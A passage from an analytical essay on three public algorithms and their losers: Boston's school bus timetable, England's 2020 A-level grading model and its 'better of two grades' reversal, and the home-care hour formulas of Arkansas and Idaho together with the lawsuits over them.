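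An online petition gathered nearly 9,000 signatures, and five city councillors asked the district to reconsider. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, first promised adjustments, then cancelled the new times for the coming year. In a statement published in Universal Hub's *BPS cancels start-time changes*, he maintained that the schedule would have met the district's academic goals but admitted that it caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

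Goodman estimates in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, published in The Regulatory Review, that withdrawing the plan lost savings of up to 15 million dollars a year. About three-quarters of high-school pupils still started school before 8:00.

### Who was protesting, and for whom?

Joi Ito, then director of MIT's Media Lab, had signed a newspaper article criticising the city's process. The designers later asked to meet him and showed him a photograph of the protesters. Ito recalls in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that nearly everyone in it was white, though white families made up only about 15% of the school system's population. He came to think that the city had given up a real improvement because families with good start times objected to losing them.

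The old timetable gives this reading some support. Elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods, and Bertsimas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between a neighbourhood's household income and its average start time. White elementary pupils would also have had the largest shift to early starts under the new timetable. The share of them starting before 8:00 would have risen by nearly 40 percentage points, compared with nearly 20 for Black pupils.

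But a photograph of a meeting shows only the people who had the time and confidence to attend. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils had also returned fewer of the district's surveys, so neither the protesters nor the survey respondents were a good sample of the families affected. Organisations that represent people of colour also opposed the plan. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the Boston branch of the NAACP and two other groups argued that parents of colour are more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours, so the same early finish would burden them more. They concluded that spreading the changes equally across racial groups did not make the plan equitable.

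Both sides can appeal to the same figures because they use different baselines. Black elementary pupils would have ended up in a fairer position relative to white pupils, but more of them would have had to start before 8:00 than under the existing timetable. Whether the plan would have made any group worse off also depends on how the groups and the outcome are defined. Goodman reports that, across pupils of all ages, the share starting between 8:00 and 9:00 would have risen to around 54% in every major racial group. Among elementary pupils alone, however, more in all three groups in the table would have had to start before 8:00. QUEST, a parents' group, asked whether distributing hardship equitably was enough to make a plan good.

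#### Did the district ask the right question?

By mid-November 2017 the district had survey answers from 6,365 parents and 2,102 school staff, and had met more than 300 people at 17 events. Many supported later high school starts. But the Boston Education Justice Alliance objected in the Bay State Banner that nobody had asked parents whether they would accept earlier elementary starts in return. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) similarly reports that few people understood the connection between the two changes.

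This criticism seems right to me only in part if "asking" means a vote on every detail, since no district could hold one.

The more serious failing was that the survey used a separate question for each start time, so a parent could support a later start for high schools without learning what her younger child would give up.

Bertsimas told K-12 Dive that it is hard to see the big picture when your own children are affected negatively. That is probably true, but a parent can see the big picture and still object that the timetable makes her family worse off for the benefit of others.

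### Is it bias to prefer what you have?

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser tested for status-quo bias by giving questionnaires to several hundred students. In one question, students imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose between four investments. Some were told that the inheritance was cash, and others that much of it was already in one of the four investments and that switching would cost almost nothing. An investment tended to be more popular when students already held it. From all their experiments, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if two options would split people evenly in a neutral choice, making one of them the status quo would give it about 59% of the vote. A shift of that size could defeat a new school timetable that 55% of families would choose if no timetable were already in place.

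A survey of Californian electricity customers by Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991) found a similar pattern outside the classroom. One group had reliable power and the other had frequent cuts. About 60% of the customers with reliable power ranked their current service first, and only about 6% preferred the other group's service at a 30% lower price. Among those with frequent cuts, about 58% preferred to keep their current service, and about 6% would pay 30% more for reliable power.

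The survey resembles the Boston case more than the inheritance question does, but it is harder to interpret. Customers who are used to power cuts may have bought lamps and a generator, just as a parent whose child starts school at 9:30 may have found a job that begins at 10:00. These people have a practical reason to keep their current arrangement. The students had no such reason, because their inheritance was hypothetical. The experiments therefore show that the bias exists, but not how strong it was in Boston.

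Some evidence suggests that Boston parents did not simply prefer the start times they already had. At the Boston Renaissance school, which started at 7:30, only 17% of parents named 7:30 as their favourite start time.

#### Rejecting a reform that most people would gain from

Resistance to change can arise without bias. In *Resistance to Reform* (1991), Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik imagine 100 voters and a reform that would give 51 of them $5 each and cost the other 49 $1 each. The net gain is $206, and if all the voters knew how the reform would affect them, it would pass 51 to 49.

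Now suppose that only 49 people know they will gain. The other 51 know that two of them will gain and 49 will lose, but not which. Each of these 51 expects to lose about 76 cents on average, since (2 × 5 − 49 × 1)/51 = −0.76. They all vote against the reform, and it fails by 51 to 49. Yet if someone had imposed it, the 51 gainers would have discovered who they were and voted to keep it. Whichever arrangement is already in place wins, even though everyone votes sensibly.

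In Boston, almost the opposite happened. The policy passed easily while families did not know their new school start times, and the protests began when they found out. Uncertainty made the reform easier to approve in principle because few parents had a specific loss to object to.

The model may still explain why so few of the people who stood to gain defended the plan. A parent could look up her six-year-old's new start time, but she could not know which high school the child would attend or what the classroom savings would buy. Ito suspects that families who liked their new times also followed the issue less closely. If the timetable had run for a few years, more people would have known what they would lose by going back.

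### Would anyone adopt the old timetable?

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a way to detect status-quo bias. People who think it would be bad to increase some quantity are asked whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present level is best. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status-quo bias. Their main example is human intelligence. Someone who opposes raising it would usually oppose lowering it too, and then has to explain why today's level is ideal.

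Parents at a school that starts at 8:30 pass this test easily, because they can oppose both 7:15 and 9:30 and explain that most families prefer something in between. It is much harder to explain why 27% would be the best share of secondary pupils to start after 8:00.

The same idea applies to the timetable as a whole. Suppose Boston had used the December plan since 1990, and an official now proposed the old timetable. She would have to argue for moving most teenagers to start times before 8:00, keeping twice as many young children at school past 4:00, and spending up to $15 million more a year on transport. She would also have to explain why Black elementary pupils should be three times as likely as white ones to start before 8:00. The School Committee would be very unlikely to approve her proposal.

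But she would have some supporters, since far fewer young children would start before 8:00 and parents who had spent years at a bus stop at 6:30 might welcome the change. Their objection to early starts would be just as good if early starts were the status quo, so the test gives no reason to dismiss it as bias. A parent's objection that her job fits the current timetable is different, because parents in the imagined city would have arranged their jobs around the December plan, and the same objection would count against the old timetable.

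The test also compares only two of many possible timetables. Bertsimas and colleagues found that Boston could reduce both early high-school starts and late elementary finishes at little or no cost. This suggests that a milder plan, with smaller savings and fewer starts at 7:15, could have kept much of the benefit for teenagers. The civil rights groups seem to have wanted something like this. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times*, the NAACP branch and the Lawyers' Committee welcomed the delay for elementary schools but continued to support later high-school starts.

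### What the district owed families who had planned around the old times

Bostrom and Ord accept the disruption caused by a transition as a legitimate reason to keep an existing arrangement. Boston families faced such disruption because they had chosen jobs, childcare and sometimes schools on the assumption that start times would stay roughly the same, and the district had barely changed them since 1990. Parents with children at several schools had worked out routines that fit each school's start time. A public body that lets people plan around its decisions for decades owes them at least fair warning before it changes those decisions.

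This argument justifies protection for as long as families need to adjust, which is usually a few years at most. A child leaves elementary school after about six years. Parents who enrol a child after the change can choose a school knowing its new start time, so the argument gives them no claim to the old one.

Boston's 1990 policy divided schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, which were supposed to swap times every five years. Nobody enforced the rotation. A family with a good start time in 2017 therefore had it partly because the district had failed to give other schools their turn, which was luck, much like drawing a lenient judge in New York. Families at schools with bad times had also arranged their lives around them. Still, enforcing the rotation would have disrupted everyone's routines every five years, so a stable timetable that spreads the popular times more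 fairly may be better than strict rotation.

#### Phasing in the change

An individual hold-harmless guarantee would not work here, because a school cannot start at 9:30 for existing pupils and 7:15 for new ones. But the district could have limited the change at each school. Michelle Wu, then president of the City Council, said that no school's start time should change by more than an hour from one year to the next. The program could apply this limit directly, because it chooses each school's start time from a list of permitted times.

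Under Wu's limit, a school moving from 9:30 to 7:15 would take three years. If the city's savings also grew in three equal steps, reaching 15 million dollars in the third year, phasing in the change would cost 15 million dollars in total, about the same as keeping the old timetable for one year. The cost could be higher, because schools passing through the popular middle slot would need buses at the same time. Some families would also have to rearrange their mornings three times instead of once, and might prefer a single change with two years' notice.

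#### Paying for childcare

Phasing in a new timetable does not remove costs that recur every year. A parent who works until five needs more childcare when school ends at 1:55, no matter how much notice she has had. Johannah Haney, a writer and Boston parent, pointed out that after-school care for two children could already cost more than $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line.

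The savings could have paid for much of the after-school care needed. One elementary school charged 325 dollars a month per child, or 3,250 dollars over ten months. At that price, 15 million dollars would buy about 4,600 places. If 25,000 of the district's 54,000 pupils were in elementary school, the plan would have increased the number starting before 8:00 by very roughly 6,000. Not all of them would need paid care, though an earlier finish would make each place more expensive. The district could therefore have compensated the families who needed it most by providing care.

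However, the district had promised to spend the savings in classrooms, so it could not also use them to compensate families. The plan might have passed the hypothetical compensation test, but parents had little reason to expect actual compensation. Offering guaranteed after-school places along with the new times would have answered the mother of five much better than explaining the algorithm.

### San Francisco tries again

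Delarue and Martin later worked with Zhen Lian on a new timetable for San Francisco, which they describe in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. The city changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year. This time the researchers gave officials a tool for exploring thousands of good enough timetables, rather than giving them a single best one. According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), officials could see how much each option would disrupt existing routines.

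San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. A new state law required later starts for older pupils, and schools were teaching online when the planning began, according to UVA Darden. The pandemic had already disrupted many of the routines that a new timetable would have changed. The earliest of the three new start times was 7:50, so no family faced a 7:15 start.

A year later, a majority of the elementary-school parents and staff who answered a survey approved of the changes. This is encouraging, but the new timetable was by then the status quo, and some of the approval may have come from the same bias that favours old timetables. Majority approval also didn't mean that nobody had lost. Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), a student's analysis of 6,304 responses, found that parents rated their satisfaction at 4.09 out of 5 on average if their school had their favourite of the three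 start times, and at 1.84 if it had their least favourite.

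## A-level grades in England: every pupil given the better of two results

Boston could go back to its old timetable, but England's exam regulator had no earlier results to restore when it withdrew its grading algorithm in August 2020, because the exams that the algorithm replaced had never taken place. Instead, it gave every pupil the better of the algorithm's grade and the grade a teacher had proposed. No pupil received a grade lower than either, but the guarantee disadvantaged people it did not cover.

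### How the algorithm set a grade

Most university applicants in England take A levels at 18, usually in three subjects. Passing grades run from A* down to E, and a U means ungraded. Universities make offers conditional on certain grades, so the results published in August largely decide who gets a place.

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams to slow the spread of the coronavirus. It wanted each pupil to receive the grade they would most likely have achieved, and national results to look much like those of other years. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers for a grade for each pupil and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) explains that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades, which they tend to overestimate. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how pupils would do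 on a good day. Had Ofqual accepted these predictions, the share of grades at B or above would have risen from 51% to 65% in a year.

The model therefore kept the teachers' ranking and, except in small classes, ignored their grades. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) gives the formula for the share of a school's pupils who should get grade k or better in a subject:

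P_k = c_k + r(q_k − p_k).

Here c_k is the share who achieved this at the same school over the previous three years. The terms p_k and q_k are the shares that national data would predict for those earlier pupils and the 2020 pupils, respectively, given their results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. The adjustment r is the share of pupils whose GCSE records Ofqual could match, for the earlier pupils or the 2020 pupils, whichever is lower.

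In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7% of a school's earlier pupils had achieved a B or better. The 2020 pupils had stronger GCSEs, which raised the share predicted from national data from 38.3% to 43.7%. The model added 89% of that increase to the school's earlier share, giving 47.5%. The top 17 of the school's 35 pupils in the teacher's ranking therefore got at least a B. The first three got an A* and the last got a U. Exam boards could then move the grade boundaries slightly to keep national results on target.

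A pupil's own GCSE results affected her grade only through the average for her class. An exceptional pupil at a school where pupils had rarely earned an A* would probably not get one, however confident her teacher was.

#### Small classes

Past results are a poor guide to the grades of a class of four, so Ofqual treated small classes differently. It measured size with the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total entry over the earlier years, an average that stays low if either number is low. Below 5, pupils received their teacher's grades. Between 5 and 15, the model combined teachers' grades with the statistics, and above 15 it used only the statistics. A school with 8 pupils this year and 24 over the previous three years has a harmonic mean of 12, so its teachers' grades counted for 30%.

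Ofqual expected that relying more on teachers' grades for small classes would favour those classes, since teachers were optimistic. It could have kept national results on target by lowering grades in larger classes, but decided against this because pupils there would then have suffered an "absolute disadvantage". They were still at a relative disadvantage, which matters when pupils compete for the same university places.

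### Who gained and who lost

The model lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades, nearly always by one grade, and raised 2.2%. About two-thirds of pupils had at least one grade lowered, while only 3% had a grade raised and none lowered (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

Ofqual tested the model by using it to predict pupils' 2019 grades. The model predicted the exact grade for 68% of pupils in history, 61% in maths and 27% in Italian, though most Italian classes are so small that teachers' grades would have counted instead. Among schools with at least ten entries, it came within one grade for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 subjects. Ofqual compares this with ordinary exams, where a different examiner might also have given a different grade. But Ofqual assumed in the test that teachers had ranked their pupils correctly, so errors in 2020 were probably more common, and an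 error of one grade is enough to lose a pupil a university place.

| School type | A or above, 2019 | Calculated, 2020 | Final, 2020 | Teachers' grades lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% | 33.8% |
| Academy | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% | 39.7% |
| Comprehensive | 19.5% | 22.1% | 32.7% | 41.2% |
| Sixth-form college | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% | 39.8% |
| Further education college | 12.3% | 13.7% | 23.9% | 45.6% |

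Independent schools gained most from the calculated grades, mainly because they have more small classes. About 8% of their entries were in classes small enough for pupils to keep their teachers' grades, compared with 0.6% in sixth-form colleges. The statistical precaution was reasonable but its result was unfair, and the reversal did not correct this at the top of the scale. The share of grades at A or above was 21 percentage points higher in independent schools than in sixth-form colleges in 2019, 27 points higher under the calculated grades and 29 points higher under the final ones. Lower down the scale, the final grades helped colleges more. The share of grades at C or above rose by 16 points in further education colleges and by 9 in independent schools, where most pupils already reached a C.

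### The reversal

Pupils received the calculated grades on 13 August, and protests followed. Four days later, Taylor (2020) announced in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* that each pupil would receive the teacher's grade or the calculated one, "whichever is higher". He apologised for the anguish the first results had caused and said that relying on appeals had burdened teachers and left pupils uncertain. Correcting the grades through appeals would have been an enormous task, since the model had lowered about 281,000 A-level grades and the university term was weeks away.

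Each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. The policy therefore satisfied the no-individual-loss rule whichever grade is taken as the baseline. Like the one-way release rule for bail, it could change a decision only in the person's favour.

But this guarantee was incompatible with keeping standards stable. Teachers had proposed an A or A* for 37.7% of entries, compared with 25.2% of results in 2019. Since no pupil could receive less than their teacher had proposed, the final share could not be below 37.7%.

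In the final results, the share of grades at A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019. The number of pupils with an A* in every subject rose from 7,688 to 14,568. Among pupils taking three A levels, the share with an A* in at least two of them rose from 4.8% to 10.6%. That share would have been 5.3% under the calculated grades.

### Why the better of two results is too high

Even if teachers had not been optimistic, taking the better of two results would have raised grades. Suppose a pupil deserves a B, and each of two independent judgments has a half chance of being a B, a quarter chance of being an A and a quarter chance of being a C. Each judgment is right on average. Among 100 such pupils, about 25 would get an A from either judgment alone. If each pupil received the better of the two, about 44 would get an A, because a pupil would miss an A only if both judgments were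 lower. About 6 would get a C instead of 25. The average grade would rise by three-eighths of a grade.

The general formula follows from the fact that the higher of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. If both judgments have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the average gap is 2σ/√π. The higher judgment therefore exceeds the truth by

σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

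on average. If a typical error is one grade, that is more than half a grade. When the errors have a correlation of ρ, the excess is

σ√((1 − ρ)/π).

At a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about 0.40σ, and at a correlation of 1 it disappears, because the two judgments always agree. In 2020 the errors were almost certainly correlated for many pupils, since the calculated grade depended on a ranking by the same teachers.

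The excess grows with σ, so the rule is most generous to pupils whose grades are hardest to judge. If errors are typically half a grade in history and a whole grade in music, a history pupil would gain about 0.28 of a grade on average, and an equally able music pupil about 0.56. Larger errors in music are not a good reason to give the music pupil a higher grade. The government also offered exams that autumn, and taking the best of three independent results would raise the excess to about 0.85σ.

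Most of the rise in 2020, however, happened because teachers' grades were higher than the calculated ones. On average, the final grades were about 0.43 of a grade above the calculated grades but only 0.02 above the teachers'. The final grade was the teacher's for 97.8% of entries, and the calculated grade was higher in only 15,939 cases. So once Ofqual had decided to let the teachers' grades stand, letting those few pupils keep their higher calculated grades raised the average very little. The formula would matter more in a system that took the better of two unbiased scores, such as one that let borrowers always use the higher of two credit scores.

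### Compared with what?

Critics of the calculated grades often described pupils as "downgraded", which assumes the teacher's grade was the proper baseline. At least two other baselines are possible, and they give very different counts of pupils made worse off.

The calculated grade was lower than the teacher's grade in 39.1% of cases. Pupils as a whole still gained compared with the previous year, since the share of calculated grades at A or above was 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019. Nobody can count the pupils who would have done better in the exam itself, and Ofqual wrote "We will never know" of those who believed they would have.

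The exam seems the right baseline in principle, because pupils had prepared for it and both grades were meant to predict its result. Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021), in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, describe the teachers' grades as judgments of what pupils would have achieved if exams had gone ahead. As a group, those judgments were too high. If the 2020 pupils had performed like those of 2019, they would not have earned about a third of the As and A*s that teachers proposed.

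However, the algorithm could get the totals right and still have taken those grades from the wrong people. Suppose ten pupils each have a 60% chance of an A, and their teacher proposes an A for all ten. In an exam, about six of them would get one. The algorithm also gives six As, to the pupils the teacher ranks highest, and lowers the other four to a B. But those four had the same chance as the rest, so two or three of them would have got an A in the exam.

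The pupils whom the exam would have disappointed cannot say so either. In the example, about four of the ten would have missed an A in the exam, but the teacher's grades give all four an A. These pupils' final grades were better than the exam results they would have received. A few others would have done better in an exam than either of their two grades, and the guarantee did not help them.

GCSEs provide some indirect evidence about the missing exams, because Ofqual applied a similar model and the same reversal to them. Ofqual compared GCSE grades with results from the National Reference Test, which a sample of 16-year-olds sits a few months earlier. At the grade 7 boundary in English, 9.3% of pupils did better in their GCSE than in the test in 2019. In 2020 the figure was 8.9% with calculated grades and 13.2% with final grades, so the calculated grades look more like ordinary exam results.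 But the differences at most other boundaries were too small to distinguish from chance, and the comparison does not show which pupils the model graded wrongly.

### Should a pupil bear a statistical error?

The best defence of the guarantee is that a grade is supposed to describe a pupil's own work. A borrower may have to accept being judged partly by how similar people have repaid, because the lender has little else to go on. But a pupil who works hard for two years expects to be able to earn a high grade, even if nobody at her school has earned one before. The regulator used a model that took away that opportunity in order to keep the school's results plausible. Whether or not her teacher was right, she can object that the regulator gave her a lower grade for a reason that had nothing to do with her.

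This is a strong argument against using the calculated grades as final results, but a weaker one for accepting every teacher's grade, because that also makes results depend on something other than a pupil's work. Suppose two equally good pupils attend different schools, and the model gives both a B. One has a generous teacher who proposed an A, while the other's teacher followed the instructions strictly and proposed a B. The guarantee gives the first pupil an A and the second a B. The second pupil's grade is no lower than the model's or her teacher's, but she now has a lower grade than an equally good pupil. Standardising grades was mainly meant to prevent this.

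A higher grade also doesn't help a pupil much if everyone else's grades rise as well. An A or A* put an entry in roughly the top 25% in 2019 and roughly the top 38% in 2020. A pupil who would have earned an A in any year kept her grade in 2020, but it set her apart from fewer others. An employer comparing her with someone who had narrowly missed an A in 2019 could have misread both certificates.

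#### University places

Collier (2020), then Ofqual's chief regulator, had warned university admissions directors on 7 August that unadjusted grades would raise the share at A or above by around 12 percentage points. She expected "considerable admission problems for some institutions". After the reversal, many more applicants met the conditions of their offers, and some courses had too few places for everyone who did.

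The government had temporarily capped the number of new students each university could take. It lifted the cap on the day of the reversal and soon allowed more places in medicine. Universities agreed to honour offers where they had room, and to offer places for the following year where they did not.

The higher grades created real gains where a course could expand. Suppose a medical school has 100 places and expects 100 of the applicants with offers to get the required grades, but 125 do. If taxpayers fund ten more places, ten people gain a place without displacing anyone. The other 15 wait a year. If the school has 100 places again in 2021, only 85 are left for new applicants, and 15 of them lose places they would otherwise have had.

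Those 15 don't appear in any comparison of teachers' grades with calculated grades, because nobody graded them in 2020. They are also harder to identify than the pupils who protested. Each knows she was rejected, but not that she would have had a place if the school had not promised it to someone else. The guarantee would break a no-loss rule that covered everyone affected by the change in grades.

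The government could have reduced the harm to later applicants by funding enough extra places in 2021 to make up for the deferred ones. This would have actually compensated those applicants, in kind and as a group. It would have been expensive in medicine, where students need hospital placements as well as teaching space, but much easier in subjects such as history.

Ofqual could also have limited the guarantee to university admissions, asking universities to honour offers based on the better result while leaving the calculated grade on the certificate. This would have protected the pupils with the most urgent losses and done less damage to the meaning of a grade. But some courses would still have been too full, and pupils would have been left with grades that almost nobody trusted by then. Given how little time remained, the blanket guarantee was a defensible emergency measure. The case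 for it would be much weaker in an ordinary year, when a regulator could investigate unusual results before publishing them.

#### The return to the old standard

If the inflation had continued indefinitely, A grades would have become much less useful, but ending it was bound to leave some pupils worse off. According to The Independent, top grades rose again in 2021, when teachers also assessed pupils, and England returned to its pre-pandemic grading standard in 2023. Pupils in 2023 could get lower grades than equally good pupils had received in 2020. They had no guarantee against this, although they might compete with the 2020 group for the same jobs.

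The current share of top grades is not good evidence that the inflation has remained. Lucas and Kenney (2026), in *A-level results 2026*, report that 28.3% of results in England were at A or above, up from 25.2% in 2019. But maths accounts for most of the small rise since 2025, and Ofqual's *A level and level 3 results 2026 at a glance* (2026) reports that maths pupils needed the same standard of work as in previous years, and attributes the increase in maths to a slightly stronger group.

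## Home-care hours in Arkansas and Idaho: cuts, court cases and protection for existing clients

Someone has to pay for every extra hour of home care, whereas giving every A-level pupil the better of two grades cost the government little directly. During the 2010s, Arkansas and Idaho adopted formulas that set how much home care disabled people could receive, and many clients got much less than before. The clients who sued mostly won, but they won because of how the states had made the cuts, so the states could still make similar cuts more carefully.

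Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for this care as an alternative to a nursing home or other institution. The federal government and the states share the cost, and each state runs its own programme.

### Arkansas replaces nurses' judgement

*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Kemp 2017), the state supreme court's opinion in the main lawsuit, describes how Arkansas changed the way it set home-care hours. For about 17 years, a state nurse assessed each client and used her own judgement to set the weekly hours of help with tasks such as bathing, dressing and eating, up to 56. From January 2016, a computer used the answers to a 286-question assessment to place each client in one of 23 tiers. Each tier had a fixed allowance, from 6 to 81 hours a week, and the nurse could not move a client whose needs did not fit the tier.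 State officials, not the algorithm, chose the hours for each tier, much as Kentucky's legislature chose the cut-off for its bail checklist.

According to the clients' lawyers, by May 2016 hours had fallen for 47% of clients, risen for 43% and stayed the same for the rest. The seven people who sued had lost an average of 43% of their hours. One of them, Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, had her allowance cut from 40 hours a week to 19. She testified that she went without food because she could not prepare meals, and that she had to stay in soiled clothes.

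The 43% who gained hours are easy to overlook because they had no reason to sue. Some of them may have had too little care when nurses set their hours. But these percentages don't show whether the change passed the net-benefit test. Total hours rose only if the average gain was at least 9% larger than the average loss, and comparing totals treats an hour that lets someone eat as equal to an hour of housework. The state does not seem to have worked this out beforehand. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that Kevin De Liban, the clients' lawyer, found that officials had not projected the size of the cuts.

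Arkansas defended the algorithm as more objective than nurses, whose decisions it considered open to favouritism. The clients replied that the state had no evidence of favouritism. The federal Medicaid agency sided with the state on the method. After a judge barred the algorithm in 2018, the agency told Arkansas that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to Arkansas Online. The baseline for clients who lost hours therefore came from a method that the state could no longer use.

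#### Mistakes in the software

Some of the cuts happened because the state's software implemented the algorithm incorrectly. In an earlier federal lawsuit, De Liban asked Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who had helped to develop the assessment, to work out one client's tier himself. This showed that the software used the wrong calculation. The vendor had installed a version that ignored problems related to diabetes, which reduced the hours of about 19% of clients. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong allowance, usually too low.

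Fries did not consider the diabetes version an error, because New York also used it, but he thought the other version suited Arkansas slightly better. Nobody seems to have defended the cerebral palsy coding.

Clients were unlikely to find such mistakes through an ordinary appeal, because they could dispute the answers on their assessment forms but could not see when the software had processed a correct answer wrongly. At one stage, 196 people had appealed and only nine had won.

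#### What the supreme court decided

The seven clients argued that Arkansas had adopted the algorithm without properly telling the public. State law requires an agency to publish a notice describing a new rule at least 30 days before adopting it. The notice mentioned a merger of two programmes and a higher rate of pay for personal care, but not the algorithm. A letter to clients had also promised that they would continue to receive the same services.

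In November 2017 the supreme court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from reassessing the seven clients. To justify the order, the clients had to show that they would probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair. As Kemp explains, the court accepted the first point because the notice had left out the algorithm, and the second because no later payment could make up for missed meals and treatments. The clients' losses therefore helped to justify an urgent order, but the rule was probably unlawful because of the omission from the notice.

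According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, a judge barred the state in May 2018 from using the algorithm for any client until it adopted the algorithm properly. The state then adopted a new rule. The judge found no fault with the procedure this time and lifted the ban (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019). The supreme court dismissed the state's remaining appeal because there was nothing left to decide (Womack, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019).

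Clients soon lost what they had won. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the clients' side, reports that Arkansas's next system found 30% of people on the programme ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal.

### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho gave each adult with a developmental disability an annual budget in dollars. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) sets out the calculation. An assessor visited the client and filled in a form about her needs, and software then added or subtracted an amount for each answer. In simplified notation, her budget was

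B(x) = c + Σ_j w_j x_j.

Here c is the starting amount, which was the same for every client under that version of the formula, x_j is 1 if answer j applies to the client and 0 if it does not, and w_j is the dollar amount which that answer adds or subtracts. One woman's calculation for 2011 began at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought her to about $30,168 before other adjustments. She then had to choose services that cost no more than the final amount.

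midpage (2015), summarising an appeal court's decision in the case, reports that Idaho changed the starting amount, the variables and their weights in July 2011. Many budgets fell, and the state's letters gave the new figure without explaining the decrease. The reason matters to anyone who wants to appeal. If B′ is the new formula and x′ is the client's new set of answers, the change in her budget is

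B′(x′) − B(x) = [B′(x) − B(x)] + [B′(x′) − B′(x)].

The difference B′(x) − B(x) is the effect of applying the new formula to a client's unchanged answers, and B′(x′) − B′(x) is the effect of changes in her answers. A client who proves that she still cannot dress herself may get an answer corrected, but she cannot recover money she lost because the state changed the weights.

#### How Idaho built the formula

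The state started with 3,512 client records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong, and then many more because identity numbers did not match or information was missing. One record listed a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set.

Idaho argued that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound result. That may have been true if the surviving records resembled the rest, but the state's own analyst found that one region was substantially underrepresented. Judge B. Lynn Winmill also thought that, with so many known errors, there were probably others that nobody had found.

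Idaho officials estimated that the formula would give an inadequate budget to 10% to 15% of the programme's 3,600 participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people. Before the state abolished human reviews of the formula's figures, reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. People with unusually low budgets were probably more likely to ask for a review, so that rate can't be applied to all participants, but it is high enough to make abolishing the reviews look reckless.

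The state also pointed out that the average participant spent less than the formula allowed. Winmill replied that "averages do not negate specifics".

### Wrong, unexplained or worse off

A client whose care falls from 56 hours to 32 could make any of three complaints. The first is that 32 is the wrong number, because of a coding error or because it does not meet her needs. The second is that nobody has told her why her hours fell. The third is that losing 24 hours is unacceptable even if the new number is accurate and the state has explained it. Only the third complaint relies on the no-individual-loss rule, and the courts were much less receptive to it than to the other two.

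| Complaint | Arkansas supreme court, 2017 | Idaho federal court, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| The decision was wrong | Did not rule on the algorithm's accuracy | Agreed that the unreliable formula violated clients' rights |
| The decision was unexplained | Agreed that the public notice was probably inadequate | Agreed that clients needed proper reasons and a workable appeal |
| The decision left the client worse off | Treated the harm as grounds for an urgent order | Refused to hold every budget-driven cut unlawful |

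The Idaho clients relied on due process, the constitutional requirement that the government follow a fair procedure before taking someone's property. An appeals court had already held that they had a property interest in their benefits. That interest entitled them to a fair procedure before losing the benefits, but did not guarantee that they would keep them.

Winmill examined this appeal procedure closely. Clients had to show that they needed more money for their "health and safety", which the state had never defined. They could not use the assessment booklet as evidence at a hearing, even though a few points in it could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Nearly 39% of clients had no legal guardian or conservator, and the state could not name any step it took to ensure that clients without family got help with an appeal. The judge ordered the state to produce plans for defining the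 phrase, making the booklet available for appeals, finding each client a competent helper and testing the formula regularly.

#### Would a correct, explained cut have been lawful?

Cutting services for budgetary reasons would probably have been lawful in most cases. The Idaho clients asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho to rule that any such cut to medically necessary services violated disability discrimination law by putting them at risk of having to enter an institution. The court refused, because this would have required the state to ignore its budget, but it left each client free to prove that a particular cut created a serious risk of institutionalisation.

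That exception protects a minimum level of care, regardless of how many hours the client had before. A woman whose hours are cut from 56 to 32 has no case under it if she can live safely at home on 32, even though the cut would break the no-loss rule by leaving her with fewer hours than before. A man who has never had more than 20 hours could have a strong case if he needs 30.

Events in Arkansas suggest the same answer. After a federal judge faulted how the state had implemented the algorithm, officials changed their notices and cut some clients' hours again. Better explanations can still prevent losses by exposing mistakes, but when a cut is accurate, they give the client at most some time to prepare.

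### Guaranteeing what existing clients had

A hold-harmless guarantee addresses the loss itself. If a client had h_i hours under the old system and would get a_i under the new one, the guarantee gives her whichever is larger. The extra care costs the state

Σ_i max(0, h_i − a_i)

hours a week across all protected clients. Unlike hypothetical compensation, this actually repays the losers. It also repays them in care, so nobody has to decide what an hour of help with eating is worth in dollars.

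#### Idaho's temporary guarantee

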